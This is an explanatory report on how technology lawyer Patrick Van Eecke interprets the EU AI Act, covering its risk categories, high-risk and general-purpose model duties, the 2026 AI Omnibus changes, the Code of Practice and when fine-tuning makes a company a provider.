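# Patrick Van Eecke on how companies should comply with the EU AI Act

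## Who is Patrick Van Eecke, and what law is he explaining?

Patrick Van Eecke is a technology lawyer in Brussels, a partner at the international law firm Cooley and a professor at the University of Antwerp. He advises companies on complying with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), a general law for those who build, sell or use AI in the European Union. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. In July 2026 the EU changed the dates of some stages with an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus. Van Eecke has been explaining the Act since before its adoption, in webinars, client notes and short remarks to the press, so much of what he has said is about earlier versions of the text.

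### From electronic signatures to AI

Van Eecke studied law at KU Leuven in Belgium and was a research fellow at Stanford. He worked for eleven years with Professor Jos Dumortier's centre for law and IT in Leuven, on subjects including the legal status of electronic signatures, according to the Belgian IT trade publication Computable. In 2003 he moved to the law firm DLA Piper from Landwell, a Belgian firm associated with PwC, according to The Global Legal Post's *Cooley hires cybersecurity team from DLA Piper in Brussels*. At DLA Piper he became co-chair of the global data privacy and cybersecurity practice. He has been a professor at Antwerp since 2004, where he teaches European information and communications law.

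Cooley (2020) announced on 1 September that Van Eecke had joined its Brussels office, which the firm had opened the year before. He became head of its European cyber, data and privacy practice and vice chair of the global practice, which he now co-chairs. According to the announcement, he has also consulted for the European Commission, national governments and multinationals. No projects are named, so this isn't evidence that he worked on the AI Act, which the Commission proposed.

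Van Eecke built his reputation in fields older than AI. The rankings in his Cooley profile are for data protection, information technology and fintech, and he sits on the boards of several law journals, including *Computer Law & Security Review*. His conference talks have moved towards AI. *Patrick Van Eecke*, his speaker page at the IAPP, the main association for privacy professionals, lists a 2022 talk on measuring the success of compliance programmes, two 2023 talks on how a data protection officer might become a "data ethics officer", and a 2025 session he moderated on a global AI policy framework.

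The most likely reason for the move is that the AI Act resembles the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, in the ways that matter most to a compliance lawyer. Both laws can apply to companies outside Europe, tie fines to worldwide turnover and require companies to keep records for a regulator. Companies that had hired a lawyer for the GDPR therefore had an obvious person to ask about the AI Act. By January 2024, months before the Act's adoption, Cooley's *The Brussels Effect* (2024) was promoting a short briefing by Van Eecke on who might have to comply.

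### A record made mostly of client material

*AI Talks* contains the fullest statement of Van Eecke's reading of the Act. It is the set of slides from a webinar he gave on 30 April 2025 with Bartholomäus Regenhardt, an associate in the same office. A Cooley blog post under both names covers the same session. According to its closing note, AI helped generate the text from the transcript and a lawyer then reviewed it, so the post is decent evidence of the points the two men made but a poor guide to Van Eecke's wording.

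Almost all of Van Eecke's other longer pieces also have at least one co-author. He wrote up the first webinar, of 30 January 2025, in a Cooley post with Enrique Gallego Capdevila, who had come with him from DLA Piper. He wrote another Cooley post, about who falls under the Act, with Gallego Capdevila and Yasmin Roland. He wrote an article of December 2025 with Jack Eastwood, and a Cooley post on the AI Omnibus with Regenhardt. Colleagues gave the third webinar in the series, on 31 July 2025, so it is not evidence of his views.

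His press remarks are blunter than his client notes, but most of them survive here only as paraphrase. The exception is an interview of August 2026 for Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026), in which he called the Act "a messy piece of legislation". For the *Financial Times* and Politico there are Cooley's own notices, a few lines each:

- Cooley's *EU Pushes Forward With Enforcing AI Act Despite Donald Trump’s Warnings* (2025) records that the *Financial Times* quoted him on how President Trump might react to the Act, and gives none of his words.
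- Cooley's *How the EU Botched Its Attempt to Regulate AI* (2025) has two of them. He told the *Financial Times* that AI is a constantly changing process and that the Commission's "fundamental error" was to treat it as a product.
- Cooley's *‘Pure Regulatory Chaos’* (2025) reports his warning to Politico that compliance work done at that point could go to waste if the rules changed. The phrase in the headline may not be his, since the notice does not attribute it to anyone.

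Cooley also sells the advice that these materials recommend. The event page for its webinars, *AI Talks* (2025), promotes the firm as "a market leader" in this work and carries a notice that the content may count as attorney advertising. The firm gains when readers believe that the law is wide, difficult and urgent, and its client notes tend to present the law that way. According to the post on scope, for instance, most organisations that use AI fall under the Act. That may well be true, but it is worth checking against the Act's text. The Politico warning that compliance work might be wasted is more credible, because a lawyer who says so risks losing fees.

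### What counts as an AI system

The Act regulates two kinds of thing, AI systems and general-purpose AI models, and Van Eecke starts with the first. His slides break the Act's definition of an AI system into seven elements:

1. It runs on a machine.
2. It works with some degree of independence from people.
3. It may go on changing once it is in use.
4. It serves objectives, whether or not anyone has spelled them out.
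5. It draws inferences from its input.
6. Through those inferences it arrives at an output, for example a forecast, a text, a suggestion or a decision.
7. The output can affect the physical world or a virtual one.

Most of the list excludes very little, because nearly all software runs on a machine, serves some objective and affects something, and the word "may" makes the third element optional. The main test is whether the system infers how to get from input to output or only follows rules that people wrote for it.

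The European Commission published guidelines on the definition on 6 February 2025. As Van Eecke and Regenhardt summarise them, a company should assess each system on its own characteristics and weigh the seven elements together. An element can be present while developers build the system and absent while people use it, or the other way round. The guidelines leave out four groups of software:

- **Mathematical optimisation.** This group covers systems that speed up or approximate well-established methods. The example is software that allocates bandwidth on a telecommunications satellite.
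- **Basic data processing.** Here the software follows fixed instructions with no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage, like a program that runs statistical checks on opinion polls.
- **Classical heuristics.** A chess program that searches through possible moves and scores positions by a preset formula belongs here, since it has learned nothing from data.
- **Simple prediction.** The example is a program that forecasts a share price by always giving the historical average.

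The first group is awkward because the slides mention logistic regression among the established methods, even though a logistic regression model is fitted to data. Lenders use such models to score borrowers, and the Act treats credit scoring as high-risk, so a bank would be unwise to assume that the exclusion covers its scoring model. Van Eecke and his co-authors repeatedly point out that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the definition means.

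Below the four exclusions, the slides list "AI washing" as a possible risk, with a question mark. The term means selling a product as AI when it is something simpler. The AI-assisted Cooley post states the point more firmly, citing "concerns" about overlabelling for marketing purposes. A product's label does not decide whether the Act applies, and a vendor that advertises ordinary rule-based software as AI may later have to persuade customers or an authority that the software is not an AI system in the legal sense.

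### Models, providers and deployers

The Act sets different duties for general-purpose AI models and AI systems. It defines a general-purpose model as one that is trained on a large amount of data, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different applications. The blog post from the April webinar gives GPT-4 and Mistral as examples of models, and ChatGPT and Le Chat as the systems built on them, which have a user interface and particular uses. OpenAI makes both a model and a system, so it has one set of duties for GPT-4 and another for ChatGPT.

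A company's duties also depend on its role. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The deployer role applies only to systems, not to models as such. The Cooley post on scope gives an example from the Commission in which the developer of a CV-screening tool is a provider and the bank that buys it is a deployer. One company can hold both roles, for instance if it sells one AI product and uses another in its own recruitment.

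One of the April slides describes a provider more loosely, as anyone who "develops, sells or puts into service" an AI system or model. Read literally, that would make every reseller a provider, although the Act has separate categories for importers (EU companies that bring in a system bearing a foreign company's name) and distributors (others in the supply chain who make it available). A later slide in the same set gives the statutory definition, which is the one to use.

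### Reach beyond the EU, and the fines

A company outside Europe can come under the Act in two main ways. The first is by supplying the EU market. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, shows that Article 2 still covers providers that place systems or models on the EU market "irrespective of whether" they have a base there. The second is by providing or deploying an AI system whose output is used in the EU. An American company that never sells software in Europe could therefore fall under the Act if its European customers rely on its AI system's results. Deployers based in the EU are covered in any case.

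Van Eecke's slides present the two routes separately. The table in the post on scope combines them, which wrongly implies that a provider that sells in the EU must also meet the output condition.

The Act's exceptions are narrow. They cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, systems and models made solely for scientific research, and development work before a product reaches the market. Free and open-source systems are also exempt, unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to the Act's transparency duties.

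Cooley's material has become more cautious about whether the Act will also shape practice where it has no legal force. The title of its January 2024 briefing refers to the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU rules to become the working standard elsewhere. In its post on the April 2025 webinar, Cooley writes that the Act's impact of this kind "remains to be seen".

The maximum penalty given in the slides is 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The slides correctly describe this as higher than the GDPR maximum, which is 20 million euros or 4%, but it applies only to the prohibited practices. For most other breaches the maximum is 15 million euros or 3%, the figure that the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) gives in its guidance on high-risk systems. In both cases the percentage is the larger amount once turnover passes 500 million euros. A company with a turnover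 of 2 billion euros could therefore be fined up to 140 million euros for a prohibited practice and up to 60 million for breaking the high-risk rules.

The Act already capped fines for small and medium-sized enterprises at the lower of the two amounts. The AI Omnibus extends this cap to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown that category, except in cases of prohibited practices. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of 100 million euros, the maximum fine for breaching the high-risk rules falls from 15 million euros to 3 million.

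### The dates as they stand in December 2026

The 2025 slides are not a reliable basis for planning. Their timeline places AI in regulated products under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit. The Act lists product laws in Annex I. The timeline also limits a 2030 deadline for public authorities to systems on the market before 2 August 2024. The original Act set that cutoff at 2 August 2026, and the amended Act sets it at the date the high-risk rules begin to apply. Other entries were correct at the time but are now out of date, most importantly the 2026 and 2027 dates for high-risk systems, which the Omnibus postponed because the technical standards were late.

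The Cooley post on the Omnibus gives the new high-risk dates correctly but is unreliable on public authorities. Its table shows 2 August 2030 replacing 2 August 2026, although its authors' slides had shown 2030 more than a year earlier. The post also applies the 2030 deadline to anyone who supplies high-risk systems for public authorities. That deadline is in Article 111, which covers systems already on the market, so a company that first sells such a system to a ministry in 2028 should not count on it.

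The table follows the amended Articles 111 and 113 in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The dates that the Omnibus did not change come from Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the consolidated text. The deadline for regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments) comes from the Cooley post. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms when the Omnibus took effect. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists the ninth and newest prohibition, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

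| Date | What applies | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force | Article 113 |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy duty and the first eight prohibited practices | Article 113(a) |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models; governance rules; penalties, except fines on those providers | Article 113(b) |
| 27 July 2026 | The AI Omnibus enters into force | Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 |
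| 2 August 2026 | General application date, including transparency duties for chatbots and AI-generated content; fines on providers of general-purpose models | Articles 50, 101 and 113 |
| 2 December 2026 | Ninth prohibited practice; machine-readable marking of AI-generated content by systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | Articles 113(a) and 111(4) |
| 2 August 2027 | General-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply; each member state must have a regulatory sandbox running | Articles 111(3) and 57 |
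| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the sensitive uses in Annex III | Article 113(c)(i) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in the regulated products in Annex I | Article 113(c)(ii) |
| 2 August 2030 | Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply | Article 111(2) |
| 31 December 2030 | AI components of the large EU IT systems in Annex X must comply, if on the market before 2 August 2027 | Article 111(1) |

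## What does he say about the risk categories and the high-risk rules?

Under the AI Act, a company's duties depend on how its AI system is used. Van Eecke and Regenhardt's April 2025 slides, *Understanding the EU AI Act*, list four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The Act prohibits practices that pose an unacceptable risk and allows high-risk systems on strict conditions. Companies must tell people that AI is involved when the risk is limited. Minimal-risk systems bring almost no duties beyond a general one to support AI literacy among staff.

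When the European Commission proposed the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would fall into the lowest risk category and face no requirements. The share is probably lower now, because the proposal predates ChatGPT and so many products now contain a chatbot or generate text and images. Even so, a company can fall under the Act, as Cooley warns most organisations using AI do, and have very little to do for most of its software.

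### Prohibited practices

The slides illustrate four of the Act's eight original prohibitions, with examples that appear to come from the Commission's February 2025 guidelines. Van Eecke and Regenhardt's examples of manipulation are a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to run a scam and one that encourages users to harm themselves. Their examples of exploiting vulnerable people are deceptive personalised offers aimed at the elderly and a system that uses addictive rewards to keep young users dependent.

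Their examples of social scoring are closer to ordinary business. In one, a private credit agency uses unrelated personal characteristics to decide on a housing loan. In another, an insurer obtains customers' spending data from a bank and uses them to price life insurance, though the data are irrelevant to eligibility. Credit scoring and life insurance pricing are both legal as high-risk uses, so a poor choice of input data can turn a high-risk system into a prohibited one.

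Whether emotion recognition is legal depends on where it is used. An employer may not use AI to infer from a frown or a missing smile that a worker is angry with customers, and a recruiter may not use such AI on candidates. An exception for medical and safety reasons covers devices that measure the stress of people working with dangerous machines. Outside workplaces and schools, emotion recognition is legal but high-risk. A shop that reads its customers' moods from their faces therefore has a high-risk system, and using it on cashiers would be illegal.

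The other four original prohibitions matter mainly to police forces and their suppliers. They cover predicting crime from a person's profile alone, scraping faces indiscriminately to build recognition databases, inferring traits such as race or religion from biometric data, and live facial identification by police in public places.

No authority could fine anyone for these practices when Van Eecke gave the webinar. He and Regenhardt pointed out that the prohibitions could still lead to court cases, because in the Commission's view they had direct effect and an affected person could ask a national judge for an injunction.

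### What high-risk providers and deployers must do

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Besides recruitment and credit, the uses in Annex III include education, law enforcement and border control. AI in a product covered by Annex I, such as a medical device or a toy, is high-risk if it serves as a safety component and the product needs third-party assessment. The AI Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that only assists the user or makes the product more efficient, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The Omnibus also moved machinery from the main high-risk regime to the EU's machinery law, which the Commission must now supplement with equivalent requirements.

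The April 2025 slides don't cover the high-risk duties, which were then more than a year from taking effect. The table lists a provider's main duties under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), as amended in July 2026.

| Duty | What the provider has to do | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and test the system before sale | 9 |
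| Data quality | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine them for bias | 10 |
| Documentation | Write technical documentation before sale; smaller companies may use a simplified form | 11 |
| Logging | Build the system so that it records events automatically | 12 |
| Information | Give deployers instructions that explain the system's purpose, accuracy and limits | 13 |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that a person can understand, override and stop it | 14 |
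| Accuracy and security | Reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 15 |
| Quality management | Run a documented system for meeting all these duties, in proportion to the company's size | 17 |
| Conformity assessment | Show that the system meets the requirements, before it goes on the market | 43 |

These duties set procedures more often than numbers. Article 9, as reproduced on the website of the Dresden data protection firm DATUREX, requires a provider to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined beforehand. For example, the maker of a CV-screening tool might decide how far shortlisting rates for men and women may differ, since the Act does not give a figure, and then measure the difference. Harmonised standards should eventually help companies make such choices, which is why their delay matters so much.

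For most Annex III systems, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. Only biometric systems on that list may need an outside assessor, known as a notified body. The maker of the CV-screening tool would assess its own product, sign a declaration, attach the CE marking and register the tool in an EU database, and no authority would need to see it before the first sale. Providers of AI in regulated products follow the procedure in the relevant product law, and including high-risk AI does not by itself mean they must use an outside assessor.

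Deployers have fewer duties than providers, mostly in Article 26. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, and ensure that any input data they control are relevant and representative. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use and alert the provider if they find a serious risk. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on those workers. Public bodies and some private deployers, including banks that score borrowers, must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

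### The decision tree for transparency

One slide turns the transparency rules into a decision tree, and it is among the most useful things in the set. Van Eecke and Regenhardt take a company through these questions:

1. Is the product a general-purpose AI model or an AI system? A model provider goes to Article 53, and the tree ends there.
2. If it is a system, is it high-risk? If so, Article 13 applies.
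3. Does the system also fall under one of the cases in Article 50? If so, Article 50 applies, whether or not the system is high-risk.

A system that is neither high-risk nor within Article 50 needs no transparency measures. Article 13 covers what providers tell their business customers, while Article 50 protects people who interact with the AI or encounter its output. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with a chatbot, unless this is obvious, and must add machine-readable marks to AI-generated audio, images, video and text. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, some AI-written text on matters of public interest, and the use of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation.

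A spam filter therefore needs nothing, and a shop's customer service chatbot needs only the Article 50 notice. A tool that ranks CVs in the background comes under Article 13. If a recruiter replaces that tool with a chatbot that interviews and scores candidates, both articles apply.

That last case shows the weakness of the four-level picture. "Limited risk" suggests a level between high and minimal, but Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* describes the Article 50 duties as applying regardless of risk class, and the tree correctly treats them that way. But the tree does not separate the provider's duties under Article 50 from the deployer's, so a company still has to work out its role first.

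Article 50's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission published its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) only thirteen days earlier. Van Eecke expected the rules to change how the public sees the law. Cooley's *AI's 'Cookie Banner' Moment*, a notice about a *Financial Times* article, reports his view that the Act had felt abstract until consumers began to see labels. He made a similar point to Axios that month.

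### Is AI a product or a process?

Van Eecke's main criticism of the high-risk scheme is that it treats a changing process as a product, which he described to the *Financial Times* in November 2025 as a "fundamental error". Cooley's notice omits his reasons, but he may mean that the rules assume a system stays the same after it is assessed. They borrow from EU product safety law, under which a manufacturer assesses a design, attaches the CE marking and sells copies. Unlike a toaster, a CV-screening tool may get new training data, a different underlying model or a new use within months of the sale.

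The Act deals with change after sale in two main ways. Providers of high-risk systems must run post-market monitoring, which means collecting and reviewing experience from the system's use to correct problems. They must also report serious incidents to the authorities. Lazaro Cabrera (2025), in *Europe’s Deregulatory Turn Puts the AI Act at Risk*, defends incident reporting because it can reveal harms that earlier risk management missed. The Omnibus kept the monitoring duty but dropped the plan for a compulsory template. The Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, only three months before the Annex III rules begin.

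The other mechanism is "substantial modification", which calls for a new assessment. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the law defines it as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Recital 128, which DATUREX also reproduces, learning after sale does not count if the provider determined the changes in advance and assessed them at the start. The initial assessment, which the provider usually carries out itself, can therefore cover planned changes as well as a fixed design.

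How well this works depends on the kind of change. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank CERRE, applies the rules to several invented cases. CERRE's members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that supported or contributed to the series the paper belongs to. In one case, a retailer buys a tool for ranking applicants to entry-level jobs, then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance data and adds analysis of candidates' videos. These changes are likely to be a substantial modification, and the retailer would become the provider, with a provider's duties. Under the Omnibus, the original vendor must then supply documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers were not to turn its system into a high-risk one.

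Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the tool on the last twelve months of applications, which could shift its results across demographic groups, or adjust the scoring weights on the vendor's settings page. The vendor might replace the underlying model with a newer one. CERRE finds that the classification depends largely on what the first assessment anticipated, which gives providers a reason to draft that assessment broadly.

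Van Eecke's criticism is too strong if he means that the Act ignores change. It is more convincing for AI systems that work together. CERRE describes a hospital where one system scores the risk of surgery and another uses the score to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. The vendor of the scoring system recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, and the scores become more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system was validated on the old scores, so its alarms may get worse even though nobody has changed it. It is possible that neither system, judged on its own, has undergone a substantial modification.

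AI agents cause a related problem, because a general-purpose agent given to all staff might start comparing job candidates even though nobody deployed it for recruitment. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one becomes a provider. CERRE considers this rule poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from the system's own behaviour, and the Omnibus did not change it.

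Defenders of the Act answer that its design can adapt. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, notes that lawmakers added a regime for general-purpose models during the negotiations and left much of the detail to a Code of Practice, which can change without a new law. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for rules of this kind. The argument is good for general-purpose models but weaker for high-risk systems, where everything after the conformity assessment is still measured against it.

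Starting with a product also makes practical sense because a regulator needs some version of a system to check. If it cannot rely on an assessment before sale, it has to monitor the system continuously or trust the company to do so. Van Eecke's remark would be more persuasive if he offered an alternative.

His description of the Act as "messy", in Axios in August 2026, is easier to defend. Vera Lúcia Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) lists unfinished standards that must serve fields as different as healthcare and policing, and a shortage of notified bodies able to assess a product under several laws at once. In the same Axios article, Amy Worley, a data protection officer at the consultancy Berkeley Research Group, replied that the Act at least provides a standard during rapid change. Van Eecke and Worley can both be right, since a company can prefer a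 messy standard to none.

### The AI Omnibus, from proposal to law

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Three weeks later, Van Eecke and Eastwood (2025) described it for businesses in *EU's AI Omnibus Proposal Offers 10 Key Changes For Cos*. They warned that further amendments were likely, and several of the points they described changed before lawmakers adopted the final text in June 2026.

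| Subject | Proposal of November 2025 | Law in force since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | Six months after the Commission finds enough compliance support in place; 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products (Annex I) | Twelve months after that finding; 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Registration of Annex III systems that providers judge not to be high-risk | No longer required | Still required, with less information |
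| Marking of AI content by systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | By 2 February 2027 | By 2 December 2026 |
| AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No new ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |

The change to fixed dates matters most for planning. Under the proposal, if the Commission had declared the standards and guidance adequate on 1 September 2026, the Annex III rules would have applied from 1 March 2027. Van Eecke and Eastwood therefore advised companies to prepare for an early start and to follow the progress of the standards, which might determine the start date. That advice was sensible in December 2025, but the start date no longer depends on the standards. Companies now have a certain date, 2 December 2027, but the rules will start then even if the standards are late again, a risk that Raposo also raises.

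The registration duty covers providers whose system falls within an Annex III use but who conclude that it poses no significant risk, perhaps because it only prepares material for a human decision. Lazaro Cabrera calls this self-exemption one of the Act's main loopholes. Parliament and the Council refused to delete the duty, as Cooley's post on the final law correctly reports. But they removed the provider's summary of its reasons and the list of countries where the system is available from the form, so the public will see which exemption a provider relies on but not why the provider thinks it applies.

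Van Eecke and Eastwood's account of the proposal does not include the new ban. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits providers from putting a system on the market if its purpose is to make such material. It also prohibits them from putting other systems on the market if those systems can foreseeably and reproducibly make it without significant technical modification and lack reasonable safeguards. The provider of an ordinary image generator could therefore break the rule if simple prompts produced realistic nude pictures of real people and the provider had done little to prevent it. Deployers break the rule only if they use a system to make such material. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so someone who makes such a picture of an acquaintance at home falls outside this ban, though perhaps not outside criminal law.

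Van Eecke and Eastwood also feared that lawmakers would not finish the Omnibus by 2 August 2026. The original high-risk rules would then have applied without the supporting standards, and companies could have faced lawsuits and uneven enforcement. Their concern was reasonable, since the Omnibus took effect only six days before that deadline.

### Systems already on the market

Under Article 111, high-risk systems that reach the market before the high-risk rules begin get lasting relief from them. The Omnibus clarifies that this relief applies to a "type and model" of system, not to each copy. Suppose a company first sells a CV-ranking system in the EU in November 2027, a few weeks before the Annex III rules start. If it sells unchanged copies to fifty more employers in 2028, those copies need no conformity assessment, because one unit lawfully reached the market in time. If the company significantly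 redesigns the system in 2029, the new version has to meet all the high-risk rules. A competitor that launches a similar product in January 2028 has to meet them from its first sale.

The relief covers "operators", which include deployers, so the fifty employers would also be exempt from the Act's high-risk duties, such as human oversight, as long as the design stays the same. The prohibitions still apply to everyone. When the rule was only a proposal, Van Eecke and Eastwood predicted that it would encourage most businesses to launch products before the deadline.

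The law is less clear about how much a company may alter a system before it loses the relief. Article 111 refers to "significant changes" in design, while recital 39 of the EU's amending law requires the design to remain "unchanged". A recital in the 2024 Act equates a significant change with a substantial modification. But that test compares the system with its first conformity assessment, and a system that came to market before the rules may never have had one. Counting units also works better for a scanner than for an online service that its vendor updates every week. Van Eecke's complaint about products and processes is stronger here than it is for the monitoring rules.

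For systems intended for public authorities, the relief ends on 2 August 2030, a date already in the 2024 Act. If the buyers in the example were ministries, their copies would have to comply by then even without a redesign. In December 2025, Van Eecke and Eastwood correctly described the date as a limit on the relief for existing systems. Because the Omnibus moves the cutoff later, more of the systems that authorities use will have until 2030.

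## What does he tell companies that build or adapt general-purpose AI models?

Providers of general-purpose AI models have had their own duties since 2 August 2025, more than two years before the high-risk rules begin. Van Eecke explained these duties in the April 2025 webinar, when the Code of Practice on how to meet them was still a draft.

### What every model provider must do

Van Eecke and Regenhardt list three duties:

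- **Technical documentation.** The provider writes one set for the AI Office and another for companies that build AI systems on the model.
- **A copyright policy.** It must set out how the provider complies with EU copyright law, including how it respects opt-outs by authors and publishers.
- **A public summary of training content.** It must be "sufficiently detailed", and the Commission has a template for it.

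The European Commission explains the difference between the two sets of documentation in questions and answers on its July 2025 guidelines for model providers. The AI Office's set covers the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy use, and the provider supplies it on request. The other set covers the model's intended tasks and technical requirements, and the provider must supply it without being asked.

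The Commission also says that a provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a model on the market. The slides leave out this duty, which may be the first one an American client of Cooley needs to meet.

According to the slides, a general-purpose model has at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Under the guidelines, a model usually qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, and it can generate language, images or video. The two measures roughly agree, since the Commission chose 10^23 FLOP as typical for a billion-parameter model trained on a lot of data. A model that can do only one narrow task may fall outside the definition even if it meets both thresholds.

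### Systemic risk and open source

The extra rules on risk management, incidents and evaluation apply only to general-purpose models with systemic risk, although one of the April slides suggests that they apply to all general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will be reached, but can argue that the model is less capable than the figure suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

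| Duty | Ordinary model | Qualifying open-source model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
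| Assessment and reduction of systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Reporting of serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its hardware | No | No | Yes |

Van Eecke and Regenhardt correctly note that the open-source exception no longer applies once a model carries systemic risk, but they leave out the conditions on the licence. Anyone must be free to use, change and share the model without paying, and the provider must publish its parameters and architecture. A company that lets people download a model but charges businesses to use it would probably not qualify.

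### The Code of Practice, from draft to final text

Van Eecke and Regenhardt describe the Code as a "bridge" between the Act's regulatory goals and providers' practical needs. For example, the Act requires providers to have a copyright policy, and the Code sets out what that policy should contain.

The slides wrongly date the Code's first draft to November 2023 and its second to February 2024. Drafting began in July 2024, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Code. Thirteen independent experts led the work, and more than 1,400 people and organisations took part. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025 in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two are for all model providers and the third only for those whose models carry systemic risk.

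**Transparency.** Under the draft, signatories would fill in a Model Documentation Form, keep it up to date and retain old versions for ten years. The final chapter includes the same form and ten-year period, which runs from the date the model goes on the market. A provider that releases a model in March 2027 and revises the form twice would keep all three versions until March 2037.

**Copyright.** Most of the crawling rules in the slides also survived. A signatory's crawlers (programs that collect web pages) may not get round paywalls, and they must obey machine-readable opt-outs such as a robots.txt file, in which a website tells crawlers what to leave alone. But the final chapter differs from the slides in some ways that matter to a provider:

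- The slides refer to "piracy domains" in general. The final text covers sites that courts or public authorities in Europe have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale infringers, which gives a provider something it can look up.
- The slides include a commitment to make reasonable efforts to find out how others had collected the datasets a signatory obtains from them. The final chapter has no such commitment.
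- Publishing a summary of the copyright policy appears in the slides as a commitment, whereas the final Code only encourages it. The public summary of training content is a separate duty under the Act and remains compulsory.

The slides cover little of the **safety and security** chapter beyond its subject, although it is the most demanding of the three. A signatory writes a framework for managing systemic risk and decides in advance how much risk it will accept. It then tests the model against those limits and reports the results to the AI Office. It must also decide who in the company is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this commitment, which divides responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people responsible must also have enough staff, money, information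 and computing power.

### What a signature is worth

Van Eecke and Regenhardt say that signing the Code helps a provider show compliance, and that the AI Office may take it into account when it monitors the provider or sets a fine. But they stress that signing brings no presumption of conformity. The Act attaches that presumption to harmonised standards, and it would oblige an authority to treat the provider as compliant unless the authority could show otherwise.

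Their reading still holds, though signing the Code now benefits a provider more than it did in April 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. For signatories, the Commission concentrates on whether they keep to the Code. A provider that doesn't sign must show compliance by other means and explain why those means are adequate.

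For a year, until 2 August 2026, the AI Office also treated signatories as acting in good faith if they had not carried out every commitment immediately. An older client note that describes a cooperative first year therefore no longer reflects what a provider can expect.

### When fine-tuning makes a company a provider

Far more companies adapt models than build them, many by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on their own data. Van Eecke and Regenhardt say in their slides that fine-tuning may make a company a model provider, but that its duties then cover only the modification. The company could, for example, add information about its changes to the existing technical documentation.

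That answer was right but gave companies no way to tell whether they counted as providers. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that, under the guidelines of July 2025, a company becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is fine-tuning that takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) shows that an earlier version of the guidelines proposed the same fraction.

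Suppose a developer trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). A common estimate allows six operations per parameter for each token:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

One third of that is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. An insurer now fine-tunes the whole model on 1 billion tokens from its claims files:

6 × 70 billion × 1 billion = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP

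The insurer has used about 0.007% of the original computing, far below the threshold. It would need 5 trillion tokens to reach it, which is more text than almost any company owns.

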